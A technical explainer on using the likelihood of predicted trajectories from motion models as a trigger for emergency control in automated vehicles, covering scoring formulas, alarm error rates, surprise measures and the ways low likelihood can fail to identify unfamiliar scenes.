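# Likelihood of Predicted Trajectories as a Trigger for Emergency Control in Automated Vehicles

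## What motion models predict and what counts as an anomaly

To plan a path through traffic, an automated vehicle (the ego vehicle) needs a forecast of where everything around it will be a few seconds from now. It gets this forecast from a motion model, a learned model that gives a probability distribution over the future trajectories of the ego vehicle or of other road users, given the scene so far. The same model can also trigger emergency control. If it gives low probability to the path the ego vehicle is about to drive, or to what another driver has just done, the ego vehicle may have reached an out-of-distribution (OOD) situation, meaning one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. A separate controller can then take over and slow down, stop or pull over.

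On 3 June 2022, a driverless car of the robotaxi company Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns where the limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, and a safety feature, the reflexive planner, braked hard. The other car then left the turn lane, went straight and struck the Cruise vehicle's rear right side. Cruise reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, and counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless turns of the same kind. Police put most of the fault on the other driver.

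### Where the motion model sits

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the scene, and perception turns the recordings into objects with positions and speeds. The decision stage forecasts possible futures and picks a course of action, which low-level controllers turn into steering and braking. The motion model runs at the start of the decision stage, before the planner.

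Some current vehicles separate prediction, planning and checking less clearly. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single decoder predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the vehicle and produces signals for checking those trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks them.

A likelihood monitor can attach to the planner's output and score the planned path before the controllers execute it. It can also run beside the motion model, where it stores each forecast and compares it with what perception measures a moment later. The fallback manoeuvre, a simpler and more cautious action such as stopping in lane, can replace the normal plan between the planner and the controllers.

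Cruise's reflexive planner had roughly that role, but it triggered on a predicted collision rather than a low likelihood. The prediction was wrong, so the car made an emergency stop for a threat that did not materialise and was left standing in the path of a real one. An assessor should therefore ask which forecast the emergency layer relies on, because a layer that uses the planner's own forecast will share its mistakes.

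### Several futures, each with a weight and a spread

The model's input is the recent motion of every road user, together with the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. It has to predict more than one future, because a car waiting at a junction may go straight or turn. For example, it might give a weight of 0.7 to a candidate trajectory that goes straight and 0.3 to one that turns left. In the design that *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (2024) describes, each candidate consists of an expected position for every time step, plus a standard deviation that expresses how far the car may stray from it. The weighted candidates together form a Gaussian mixture, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the de facto standard in the field in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*.

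The number of candidate trajectories varies. *Narrowing the Coordinate-frame Gap in Behavior Prediction Models* (2022) gives about ten as typical, while several models that Wu and colleagues examine start with 64 and cut them to five or six. The prediction horizon is short; with the driving data in *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a model has to forecast the next five seconds from the previous five.

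Engineers train these models on driving logs, where each example pairs a scene with the trajectories recorded over the next few seconds. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded trajectories as likely as possible. In practice, it does this by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, so a higher NLL means a less expected trajectory. The training objective includes no measure of safety, so a low likelihood means only that drivers in the logs seldom followed such a trajectory in scenes the model treats as similar.

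Many models depart from the textbook procedure in a way that matters for an alarm. Training a mixture directly tends to make all the candidates collapse onto nearly the same path, so developers use a "winner-take-all" rule, which updates only the candidate closest to what actually happened. This keeps the candidates diverse, but Wu and colleagues argue that the weights lose much of their meaning. The rule splits one manoeuvre, such as driving straight on, into many near-duplicates, so common, correct behaviour can end up with a low weight. Anyone who plans to build an alarm on an existing forecaster's output should first find out how its developers trained it.

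### Density is not probability

A trajectory likelihood is a probability density. Position is continuous, so the probability that a car will occupy one exact point is zero. The model instead outputs probability per square metre, which can exceed 1 and must be integrated over an area to give a probability.

The likelihood of a motion depends on how widely the model's forecast is spread as well as on how odd the motion is. Suppose the model predicts that a parked car will stay put over a single time step, with a spread of 10 cm in each direction. The density at the centre of that forecast is about 16 per square metre. For a car leaving a junction, with a spread of 2 metres, the density at the centre is about 0.04. The second car can therefore follow the most likely path exactly and still score 400 times lower than a parked car that stays put. The parked car would have to shift by about 35 cm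 to score as low.

Some models output probabilities rather than densities. Waymo's MotionLM, for example, generates each step of a trajectory as a discrete motion token from a finite vocabulary, so its output cannot exceed 1. A threshold set for one kind of model therefore has no meaning for the other.

### Plan likelihood and outcome likelihood

The phrase "likelihood of predicted trajectories" covers two quantities that engineers compute at different times and for different purposes.

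Plan likelihood concerns the ego vehicle's own intention. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) train a model on expert driving and compute how likely a given plan is to have come from an expert in the current scene. They use this score, which is available before the vehicle moves, as a proxy for the plan's quality. The idea goes back at least to *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018), which uses a similar score to distinguish plans that end on the road from plans that end off it.

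Outcome likelihood is the probability density that an earlier forecast assigned to the motion that followed. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) includes a detector based on this measure among its baselines. It fires when the likelihood of a road user's observed positions drops below a threshold. Detection is delayed because the monitor can compute the likelihood only after the motion has happened. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) points out that the true future is unavailable when the vehicle has to judge a scene, and instead has a model use the first half of the motion already observed to forecast the second half.

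In the Cruise crash, outcome likelihood would presumably have fallen once the oncoming car began to leave the turn lane, with little time left to act. Plan likelihood might have fallen sooner, because drivers rarely stop suddenly halfway through a left turn, so the emergency braking itself would have been improbable. Any monitor on plan likelihood therefore needs a rule for manoeuvres that are unusual because they are emergencies.

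### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast can be vague because more than one future is possible. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a driver who reaches a T-junction without indicating. No amount of data would reveal which way that driver will turn, so this uncertainty, called aleatoric or data uncertainty, is irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. It arises, for instance, when a fleet starts work in a new city and what its model learned in the old one is no longer enough. More data from the new city would reduce it.

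Uncertainty like that at the T-junction is a normal part of driving, and a planner can handle it by leaving room for both turns. Epistemic uncertainty, however, should make engineers distrust the whole forecast. An alarm based on a single low likelihood cannot distinguish between the two, because a broad forecast gives low density to every path.

A common remedy is to train several models on the same data and compare them. Filos and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of a plan's log-likelihood across such an ensemble. The rationale is that the models should agree in familiar scenes, where the same data constrained them all, but may disagree in unfamiliar scenes, where training did not force them to agree. The method fails if all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

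### Rare, unfamiliar, mispredicted, dangerous

In this field, "anomaly" can mean a rare event, a scene unlike the training data, a wrong forecast, or a situation in which someone may get hurt. These often coincide, which is why a likelihood alarm looks attractive, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose a driver makes a U-turn on a wide, empty street, far ahead of the ego vehicle. U-turns are rare, but the logs contain some, and the model included one among its candidates with a weight of 1%, about how often drivers make them there. The outcome likelihood is low even though the scene is familiar, the forecast was sound and no one is at risk.

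Malinin and colleagues limit their training data to dry weather in Moscow and include Ann Arbor among their test cities. For a model trained on that data, a light shower in Ann Arbor is out of distribution (OOD) by construction. Yet rain is not rare, and the car ahead may keep its lane as predicted without anything dangerous happening. Malinin and colleagues stress that a model can remain accurate on shifted data and can also do badly on poorly represented cases from its training distribution.

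Being OOD also differs from being outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers designed the vehicle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for the European market. Chinese traffic signs are outside its domain, but the model may also not have learned a European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though that sign is inside the domain.

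Farid and colleagues give the standard example of a wrong prediction on its own. The model predicts that a car will stay in its lane, but the car turns left, away from the ego vehicle. Neither the turn nor the road is unusual, and the error does no harm. If the car had turned right, into the ego vehicle's lane, an error of the same size could have caused a crash.

A situation can be dangerous even when the model predicted it correctly. Suppose a driver signals and merges into a gap that is too short. This maneuver is common in driving logs and the model forecast it correctly, but the ego vehicle still has to brake at once. Some hazards are not road users. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an unoccupied one failed to stop fully for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The flooded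 road may well have been rare and unfamiliar too, but a monitor that tracked only the motion of other cars would not have detected it.

Real incidents tend to mix the categories. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* concerns Waymo software that could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle sitting at a persistent angle to the tow truck. Waymo (2024) reports that one of its vehicles hit a pickup being towed this way, and that a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. The scene was rare, the forecast was wrong and the result was a collision. The repetition points to epistemic uncertainty rather than unpredictable behavior by the tow driver, as does the fact that a software update fixed the fault.

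### Counting an alarm's errors

An assessor tests a monitor by labeling a set of cases as normal or anomalous and counting how often the alarm fires. The counts below are invented.

| | Normal cases | Anomalous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fires | 20 | 40 |
| Alarm stays silent | 980 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases in which the alarm fires. If it fires in 20 out of 1,000 normal cases, the FPR is 2%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of anomalous cases in which the alarm does not fire. If it does not fire in 10 out of 50 anomalous cases, the FNR is 20%.

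Papers define the false negative rate (FNR) differently. Farid and colleagues define it as the probability, over the random forecasts their detector samples, that an anomaly occurs and the alarm misses it. A joint definition like this would divide the table's 10 misses by all 1,050 cases, giving just under 1%, about one-twentieth of the miss rate among anomalies alone.

Both rates change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises them across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so chance level is 50%. For example, if three normal cases have NLLs of 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies have NLLs of 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

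These figures mean little unless the reader knows who labeled the anomalies and by what rule. Malinin and colleagues label by city and weather, while Farid and colleagues label by whether the situation turned out markedly worse for the ego vehicle's plan than the forecasts implied. A monitor that ranked every rainy scene as more anomalous than every dry one would score 100% against a label for rain, but it could still miss every car that turns into the ego lane.

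## How to score a trajectory by its likelihood

A motion model outputs a distribution, but an alarm needs a single number to compare with a threshold. To get that number, engineers compute the density of a trajectory and then combine densities over time steps and road users. The density formula is standard, but engineers can combine the densities in different ways, and their choices change which situations set off the alarm.

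### Scoring the ego vehicle's plan

Write x for the scene and y for the plan, which is a list of positions s₁, s₂ and so on, one per time step. Deep imitative models, which learn to copy an expert driver, compute plan likelihood as a product of one density per step. Filos and colleagues use the form

q(y | x) = ∏ₜ N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

Here N is the normal density, μₜ is the position the model predicts for step t, and Σₜ is the covariance, which describes how far and in which direction the position may deviate from μₜ. A neural network computes μₜ and Σₜ from the scene and all earlier positions in the plan, so the model is autoregressive. The dependence on earlier positions lets a product of normal densities represent quite different manoeuvres, because once a plan starts to veer left, the predictions for later steps move left too.

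In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, the predicted position is μₜ = 2sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂ + mₜ. The terms before mₜ continue the motion at constant velocity, and mₜ is a learned correction. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s, the steps are 0.1 s apart, and the plan brakes at 8 m/s². Each position then falls 8 cm short of the constant-velocity prediction. With a standard deviation of 4 cm and no learned correction, every step is two standard deviations from its prediction. One such step is not unusual, but a stop from 10 m/s takes about twelve, and together they make the plan very unlikely. A trained network would probably adjust its predictions after the first few steps of braking, so most of the drop in likelihood would come from those steps.

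Products of dozens of densities quickly become too large or too small for a computer to handle, so engineers add logarithms instead:

NLL = −Σₜ ln N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

For a single coordinate with predicted value μ and spread σ, each term of this sum is

ln σ + ½ ln 2π + (s − μ)² / 2σ²

The constant ½ ln 2π is about 0.92. The term ln σ grows as the forecast becomes less certain, and the squared term grows with the deviation, measured in standard deviations. In the braking example, the squared term adds 2 per step, or about 24 over the whole stop.

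Valid log-likelihoods can be surprisingly large. Over roughly 8,000 planning rounds in a driving simulator, *Deep Imitative Models* reports a mean log-likelihood of about 104 for the chosen plans, which corresponds to a density of about 10⁴⁵. Each plan had 40 steps with two coordinates each, so the average is only 1.3 per coordinate. If positions are in metres, a bell curve with a spread of 11 cm has that log-density at its centre.

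The same paper directly tests such a score as a detector of bad plans. The planner searched for the plan with the highest sum of log-likelihood and a term for reaching a given goal. A low score therefore meant that even the best plan it could find was poor. The threshold was one standard deviation below the mean score on validation scenes, with the expert's own final position as the goal. On 1,650 test scenes, the detector accepted 89.4% of plans that led to where the expert had gone and only 2.5% of plans that led to a point shifted 2.5 metres off the road.

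That is an FPR of 10.6% and an FNR of 2.5%. The paper's headline figures, 97.5% recall and 90.2% precision, assume that half of all plans are bad, a rate no working planner would produce. The detector also rejected 26% of plans towards ordinary points 20 metres ahead on the route, though many of these plans were presumably fine. Because the score included the goal term, the test does not show how well likelihood would work alone.

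An ensemble gives the ego vehicle several likelihoods for the same plan, which it has to combine into one score. Filos and colleagues try the average log-likelihood and the minimum, which uses only the value from the model that rates the plan least likely. Suppose three models give one plan log-likelihoods of 100, 98 and 60 and another plan 80, 82 and 79. The first plan has the higher average (86 against about 80), but the second has the higher minimum (79 against 60).

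### Scoring other road users

For other road users, most forecasters output a handful of candidate trajectories with weights, as the previous section described. The density of an observed trajectory is then

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(sₜ; μₖₜ, Σₖₜ)

where πₖ is the weight of candidate k. The monitor computes a product over time for each candidate, multiplies it by the candidate's weight and adds up the results.

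It is also possible to score one instant at a time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a Waymo paper on quantifying surprising behaviour in traffic, combines the candidates' bell curves at a single moment into one Gaussian mixture and compares it with the car's position at that moment. This works well for a single moment, but multiplying such mixtures to score a whole trajectory gives a different result from the formula above. Suppose a driver makes a turn to which the model gave a weight of 0.1. The formula for whole trajectories adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the NLL once for that small weight. Multiplying the separate mixtures adds it at every step, for a total of 23 over ten steps. It also treats the steps as unrelated, so a trajectory that jumped back and forth between the turning path and the straight one would score better than a clean turn.

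The formula for whole trajectories has a similar weakness within each candidate, because it treats deviations at successive steps as independent. If a car drifts 0.9 metres to one side of a forecast with a spread of 0.3 metres and stays there, the squared term adds 4.5 at every step. Over ten steps, this single deviation adds 45. An autoregressive model would count it roughly once, because it would predict the later positions from the displaced one.

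### A worked example

For example, a model might predict a single coordinate for one car, its lateral offset from the centre of its lane after one second. The predicted offset is 0, with a spread of 0.3 metres. If the car is actually 0.3 metres off centre, the NLL is −1.20 + 0.92 + 0.5, or about 0.2. If it is 1.5 metres off centre, halfway into the next lane, the squared term rises to 12.5 and the NLL to about 12.2. The model assigned the larger offset a density about 160,000 times lower than the smaller one.

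Now suppose the model had allowed for a lane change by giving a weight of 0.9 to the original forecast and 0.1 to a second one with a mean of 1.75 metres and a spread of 0.5 metres. The NLL of the 1.5-metre offset falls to about 2.7, nearly all of it due to the small weight.

If the model instead does not account for lane changes and makes a single wide forecast, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.5 metres, the NLL of the same offset falls even further, to about 1.8.

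| Forecast | NLL at 0.3 m | NLL at 1.5 m | NLL at 1.5 m on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, spread 0.3 m | 0.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| With lane-change mode | 0.3 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Single, spread 1.5 m | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With an alarm threshold of 4, only the original forecast would trigger the alarm for the 1.5-metre offset. The model with the lane-change mode would not, because it accounts for the one driver in ten who moves over here. It would still trigger the alarm if the car went 1.5 metres the other way, where there might be a kerb. The vague forecast would not trigger the alarm for a 1.5-metre offset in either direction, and it also gives ordinary driving a worse score than the other two do, at 1.3.

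This is awkward for a safety monitor, because a good forecaster should widen its forecast in an unfamiliar scene, and doing so makes the alarm least sensitive when the model is most uncertain. An engineer could also reduce the number of alarms just by switching to a model with vaguer forecasts. It therefore makes sense to log the spread of the forecast along with the NLL, and to treat a sudden increase in spread as a separate warning sign. Likelihood can fail to identify unfamiliar scenes in other ways, even when the forecast is narrow.

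### Units and thresholds

The value of a density depends on the units. If the engineers in the example switch from metres to centimetres, every density becomes a hundred times smaller and every NLL increases by ln 100, or about 4.6. The 0.3-metre offset now scores 4.8 instead of 0.2. With the threshold still at 4, the alarm would go off for a car that is keeping its lane.

The shift applies to each coordinate at each step. For a plan with 40 steps and two coordinates, it totals about 368, so the mean log-likelihood would go from 104 to −264 with no change in the model or the driving. Rescaling the coordinates before training, a common practice in machine learning, has the same kind of effect unless the log-likelihood is corrected afterwards.

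If every trajectory has the same number of steps, changing the units adds the same constant to every score. This preserves their order and therefore the AUROC, but it makes a threshold set for one model meaningless for another. Two models can also differ in their time steps, horizons and the spread they typically predict, and no conversion factor corrects for all of that.

The usual remedy is to run each model on normal driving and set the threshold from the scores it produces there. *Deep Imitative Models*, for example, sets the threshold one standard deviation below the mean score. If the units change, the threshold changes with the scores. But developers have to set it again whenever they retrain the model, even if the new version is better.

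### Combining steps and road users

Tracks often differ in length. For example, a car that has just come out from behind a truck may have only half a second of history. This makes the total NLL hard to compare between tracks, and the units can change which track appears more likely. At −1.3 per coordinate in metres, with two coordinates per step, a normal plan of 10 steps has a total NLL of −26 and a normal plan of 40 steps has −104, so the longer plan appears more likely. In centimetres the totals are about 66 and 264, so the longer plan appears less likely.

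Dividing the total by the number of steps removes this problem and does not change the ranking when all tracks have the same length. Short and long tracks are still not fully comparable, because an average over fewer steps fluctuates more. If a Gaussian forecast is correct, the NLL of one coordinate at one step has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over 5 independent steps reduces this to 0.32, and averaging over 40 reduces it to 0.11. A threshold of 0.3 above the normal level would therefore cause frequent false alarms on short tracks and few on long ones. Setting separate thresholds for different track lengths is safer.

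Averaging also dilutes short events. If one step out of 40 scores 12 higher than normal, the average rises by only 0.3. A monitor meant to catch a brief swerve can use the worst step or the worst half-second instead, but it will then react to every tracking glitch too. Adding up evidence over successive forecasts is a more careful way to handle this trade-off.

The monitor must also combine scores across road users, and here the case against averaging is stronger. Suppose one car swerves and scores 12.2 while every other car scores 0.2. The average is 2.6 with five cars in view and 0.8 with twenty, even though the swerve is equally dangerous in both cases. If the monitor uses the highest score instead, the result is 12.2 in both.

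Taking the maximum over road users makes false alarms more likely as the number of road users grows. If an ordinary car exceeds the threshold 1% of the time and cars behave independently, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 5% with five cars and 18% with twenty. The threshold for the worst road user therefore has to rise with the number in view. The choice of which road users to count also matters. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who unexpectedly crosses a road in a nearby park, which doesn't concern a driver passing on a highway.

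### When each score is available

Plan likelihood lets the ego vehicle judge a whole plan, such as one of the four-second plans in *Deep Imitative Models*, before driving any of it. A sudden move by another driver affects the score only if it changes the scene or the plan.

The wait for an outcome likelihood depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Checking a forecast for one second ahead takes one second, but checking one for a tenth of a second ahead provides little information, because a heavy vehicle can hardly deviate in so short a time. In an example with invented but physically plausible figures, a car begins to swerve with a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² just as the model issues its forecast, and three seconds later it has settled in the next lane, 3.5 metres away.

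| Time since forecast | Spread | Actual offset | Standard deviations | Added to NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 s | 0.12 m | 0.25 m | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 s | 0.3 m | 1.0 m | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The swerve is indistinguishable from ordinary wobble after 0.2 seconds. It is clear after one second, but by then the car is already a metre off its path. Waiting longer makes the swerve harder to detect again, because the range of forecast positions widens with time while the car stops moving sideways.

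A monitor can produce a new score at every time step by storing old forecasts and comparing the car's current position with the forecast made a fixed interval earlier, say one second. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues call this interval the history window. Besides producing only small deviations, a very short window makes a swerve look normal once it is under way, because each new forecast already takes the swerve into account.

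### Measures of surprise

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues compare four measures, two established and two of their own. Surprisal is the negative log probability of what happened, −log P(x). It is the discrete counterpart of the NLL. Because a car's position is continuous, they divide it into bins and use the probability of each bin.

They find two faults with surprisal. It depends on the size of the bins and grows without limit as the bins shrink, which is the problem of units in another form. It is also above zero even when the most likely outcome happens. An earlier formula, which its developers had tested against people's own reports of surprise, gives zero in that case, but its value shrinks to zero for every outcome as the bins get smaller.

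Residual information solves both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one:

residual information = log( max P / P(x) )

Both quantities in the ratio have the same units, which cancel, so no bins are needed. The densities for the parked car and the car leaving the junction in the previous section differed by a factor of 400, but both cars score zero if they follow the most likely path. In the lateral-offset example, the 1.5-metre offset scores 12.5 with the narrow forecast, 2.8 with the lane-change mode and 0.5 with the vague forecast. The correction therefore makes scores comparable between models with different units, but a vague forecast still gives the same offset a lower score.

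Dinparastdjadid and colleagues point out that all four measures give less surprise when the forecast was uncertain, and they do not regard this as a fault. It is sensible if the aim is to model people, since a driver who had no idea whether a pedestrian would stop is less surprised when the pedestrian walks on. The same property is a hazard in an emergency monitor, which has a different purpose.

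The remaining two measures compare forecasts with each other. At each moment, the monitor measures how much a new forecast differs from an earlier one for the same time in the near future. This reduces the wait for outcomes. If a car ahead brakes hard, its position barely changes at first, but its predicted position changes much more.

The established measure of this kind, Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old forecast P(x) to the new one, P(x | y), where y now stands for the new observations:

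∫ P(x | y) log( P(x | y) / P(x) ) dx

Bayesian surprise rises with any new information, even when that information is reassuring. Suppose the old and new forecasts have the same centre, but the spread narrows from 0.3 metres to 0.1. The car is doing exactly what the model predicted, yet the divergence is 0.65. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a car driving along a highway with its turn signal on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal. Bayesian surprise rises when either turns out to be true, though neither would surprise anyone.

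Their own measure, antithesis, is the same integral taken only over positions that were unexpected and have become more likely. A position qualifies if the old forecast gave it a log-density below that forecast's average and the new forecast gives it a higher density than the old one did.

For a single bell curve, the condition on the old forecast is that the position must be more than one standard deviation from the centre. In the example of the narrowing forecast, no position meets both conditions, so antithesis is exactly zero. If the new forecast instead has its centre at 1.5 metres with a spread of 0.1, antithesis rises to about 13. With the vague old forecast, which had a spread of 1.5 metres, antithesis would reach only about 1.4. One standard deviation is a generous definition of "outside expectations", since nearly a third of normally distributed outcomes lie beyond it. Dinparastdjadid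 and colleagues mention that one could make this limit adjustable.

They demonstrate the measures on two conflicts between other drivers, recorded by nearby Waymo vehicles. In one, a car suddenly cuts in front of the vehicle to its left. In the other, a car stops abruptly in the middle of a right turn, and the driver behind has to respond. They split each car's motion into sideways and forward components, so that the cut-in shows up in the sideways signal and the braking in the forward signal. Surprisal stayed visibly above zero outside the surprising moments, especially in the braking event, and antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise.

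Shorter history windows gave lower peaks of antithesis, and longer windows made the peaks begin earlier. The lookahead time, which is how far ahead the compared forecasts reach, had no consistent effect. The shortest setting, 0.2 seconds, gave the highest peak for the cut-in and the lowest for the braking. Both events were chosen because they were surprising, so they can show that the measures respond to surprises but not how often the measures would respond during ordinary driving.

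Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed their surprise formulas for purposes other than triggering a fallback manoeuvre. One is to find traffic conflicts in recorded data. Close passes are common and often deliberate, as when a cyclist cuts behind a moving car, so requiring surprise as well as closeness should reduce false detections. Another is to study how fast people respond, measured from the first surprising evidence. They also suggest measuring how predictable an automated vehicle is to others, and mention doing this on board the vehicle. Emergency control is therefore a new use for the formulas, and misses and false alarms have different consequences there than in the intended uses.

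A larger test on motorway data gave mixed results. Mao's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, applied the surprise measures to cars cutting in and compared them with time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead in seconds. It used normal driving to set the thresholds for the surprise measures. Of the 1,225 events detected by either approach, both detected 941, time headway alone detected 275, and the surprise measures alone detected only nine.

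Mao also compared each measure's ranking of events with manual labels of risky cut-ins, using average precision, a summary over all thresholds in which 1 is perfect. Headway scored 0.982, antithesis 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and residual information 0.781. Mao defined a critical event by a headway of three seconds, which favours headway in this comparison. The forecasts were also crude, since they assumed constant velocity and used no learned model. Still, the order of the surprise measures fits the argument for comparing forecasts with each other instead of waiting for positions to diverge. For a plain cut-in, adding a likelihood to a monitor that measures the gap may help little.

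### Scoring a model's own samples

All the scores so far need a particular trajectory, either planned or observed. A recent robotics method instead scores the current state by how well the model can continue from it. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a robot hand that turns a screwdriver. The hand's motion model is a diffusion model, which generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

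The method generates several trajectories from the current state. It estimates each trajectory's likelihood by adding noise at a few different levels and measuring how well the model can remove it. When the average estimated likelihood falls below a threshold, the hand interrupts its task and makes a recovery movement, such as lifting a finger that has slipped and placing it back on the screwdriver.

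In simulation, with random pushes against the screwdriver, the hand turned it by 1.51 radians on average with recovery and 1.15 without. This supports the combination of detector and recovery, but Kumar and colleagues do not report separately how often the detector raised a false alarm or missed a problem. They also tried a controller that steered directly towards states of higher likelihood, and it dropped the screwdriver in 96% of recoveries, so a score that is good enough to detect a problem may still be a poor guide to choosing the next action.

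The method would need changes before it could be used for driving. It assumes that everything is at rest before each action, and planning a recovery for the screwdriver took about eight seconds, which is too long for a car in traffic. The detector might be easier to transfer because it does not need a finished plan or have to wait for the outcome. However, it scores trajectories with the same model that generated them, so if the model generates familiar-looking trajectories in a strange scene, they could still score well.

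## When low likelihood fails to identify unfamiliar situations

Plan likelihood can stay high in an unfamiliar scene, a weakness it shares with the robot hand's detector. For every scene x, the density q(y | x) must integrate to 1 over all possible trajectories y, so some trajectories get a high density even in a scene that is nothing like the training data. If the logs contain only dry streets and the road ahead is flooded, the model could easily assign a high density to driving straight on.

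The NLL of the scene and the trajectory together would be

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log q(y | x)

The term −log p(x) would rise in an unfamiliar scene, but a motion model provides only the other one.

### Extrapolation

A motion model's network reduces the scene to a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute the predicted positions and their spread. Maximum-likelihood training shapes this calculation only for scenes like those in the logs. In other scenes, the forecast may become vague, but it may also stay narrow and be wrong. For example, if a model trained on crossroads but never on roundabouts represents a roundabout only as a junction where the road continues on the far side, it may predict a path straight over the central island with a spread of 30 cm. A plan that follows this path will then have a high likelihood.

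Planning makes this worse because a planner that searches for the most likely plan tends to find plans whose likelihood the model overestimates. In an example from Filos and colleagues, three models score the same three plans in an unfamiliar scene, and two of the models each give their best score to a plan that ends in catastrophe. If the vehicle used only one of those two models, the planner would choose the catastrophic plan, and a monitor that used the same score would not flag it.

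Filos and colleagues note that deep imitative models trained in one simulated town completed an established driving benchmark in another town almost every time. But on roundabouts, which the training data did not include, such a model reached its destination without an infraction in only 20% of trials.

Outcome likelihood is less prone to this problem, because other drivers do not choose their movements to match the model's predictions. But it also stays high if everyone in an unfamiliar scene happens to drive as predicted.

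### Why the best score is not a normal score

Density can mislead even when the model is exactly right. The Shifts data of Malinin and colleagues has 25 future positions for each car, one every fifth of a second. With two coordinates per position, a trajectory is a point in a 50-dimensional space. Assume that each coordinate deviates from its predicted value independently and follows a bell curve. The log-density of a trajectory then lies below the peak by

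½ (z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₀²)

where each z is a deviation measured in standard deviations. The squares average 1, so a normal trajectory lies about 25 nats below the peak, give or take 5. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, and 25 of them correspond to a factor of about 70 billion.) Only about one normal trajectory in 20,000 comes within 10 nats of the peak.

A trajectory that matches the forecast exactly at all 25 steps would have a higher likelihood than practically every trajectory a fleet could record, because no driver is that regular. A fault, however, could produce such a trajectory. If the perception system loses a car behind a truck and fills the gap by extrapolating the car's last known motion, the result may be unnaturally smooth and have a very high likelihood.

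This happens because the number of trajectories that fall in a region depends on its volume as well as its density. Density is highest at the centre, but there is far more space further out, so nearly all samples fall in a shell around the centre. Statisticians call this shell the typical set.

The figure of 25 nats, give or take 5, depends on deviations being independent from one step to the next, which they are not when a car drifts to one side and stays there. In the extreme case, where a driver holds the same deviation for all 25 steps, normal trajectories still average 25 nats below the peak under a model that treats the steps as independent. But about a third of them come within 10 nats of it, so a very regular trajectory would no longer stand out. With an accurate autoregressive model, the remaining deviations are close to independent, and a very regular trajectory stands out again.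 How serious the problem is for a given vehicle depends on how its model handles successive steps, which engineers can check by plotting the scores of normal driving.

### Image models and the typicality test

In the best-known demonstration, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN, than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The effect did not occur when the models were trained on SVHN instead. Part of the explanation was that the house numbers have similar average colours to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, which puts them closer to the centre of the distribution. The counterpart in traffic might be slow, straight driving in a new city, which could easily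 receive a higher likelihood than driving through a busy junction in the city used for training.

A follow-up by Nalisnick and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), proposes to treat scores that are too good as suspicious as well. The test raises an alarm for a batch of M inputs if

| (1/M) Σₘ (−log q(xₘ)) − H | > ε

where H is the model's entropy, meaning the average NLL of its own samples, and ε is a tolerance set on normal data. In the 50-dimensional example with independent deviations, the perfectly regular trajectory scores 25 nats better than average. That is five standard deviations, so the test would catch it.

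The typicality test works best on large batches, because averaging reduces the normal variation. A vehicle rarely has such a batch, and successive frames are too similar to serve as one. The test also accepts any trajectory whose errors add up to the usual total. Suppose a car follows the forecast perfectly except at one step, where it jumps by seven standard deviations in one coordinate, or 2.1 metres if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The squared term is about 25 nats, which is what a normal trajectory accumulates over all 50 coordinates, so both the plain NLL and the typicality test would accept it.

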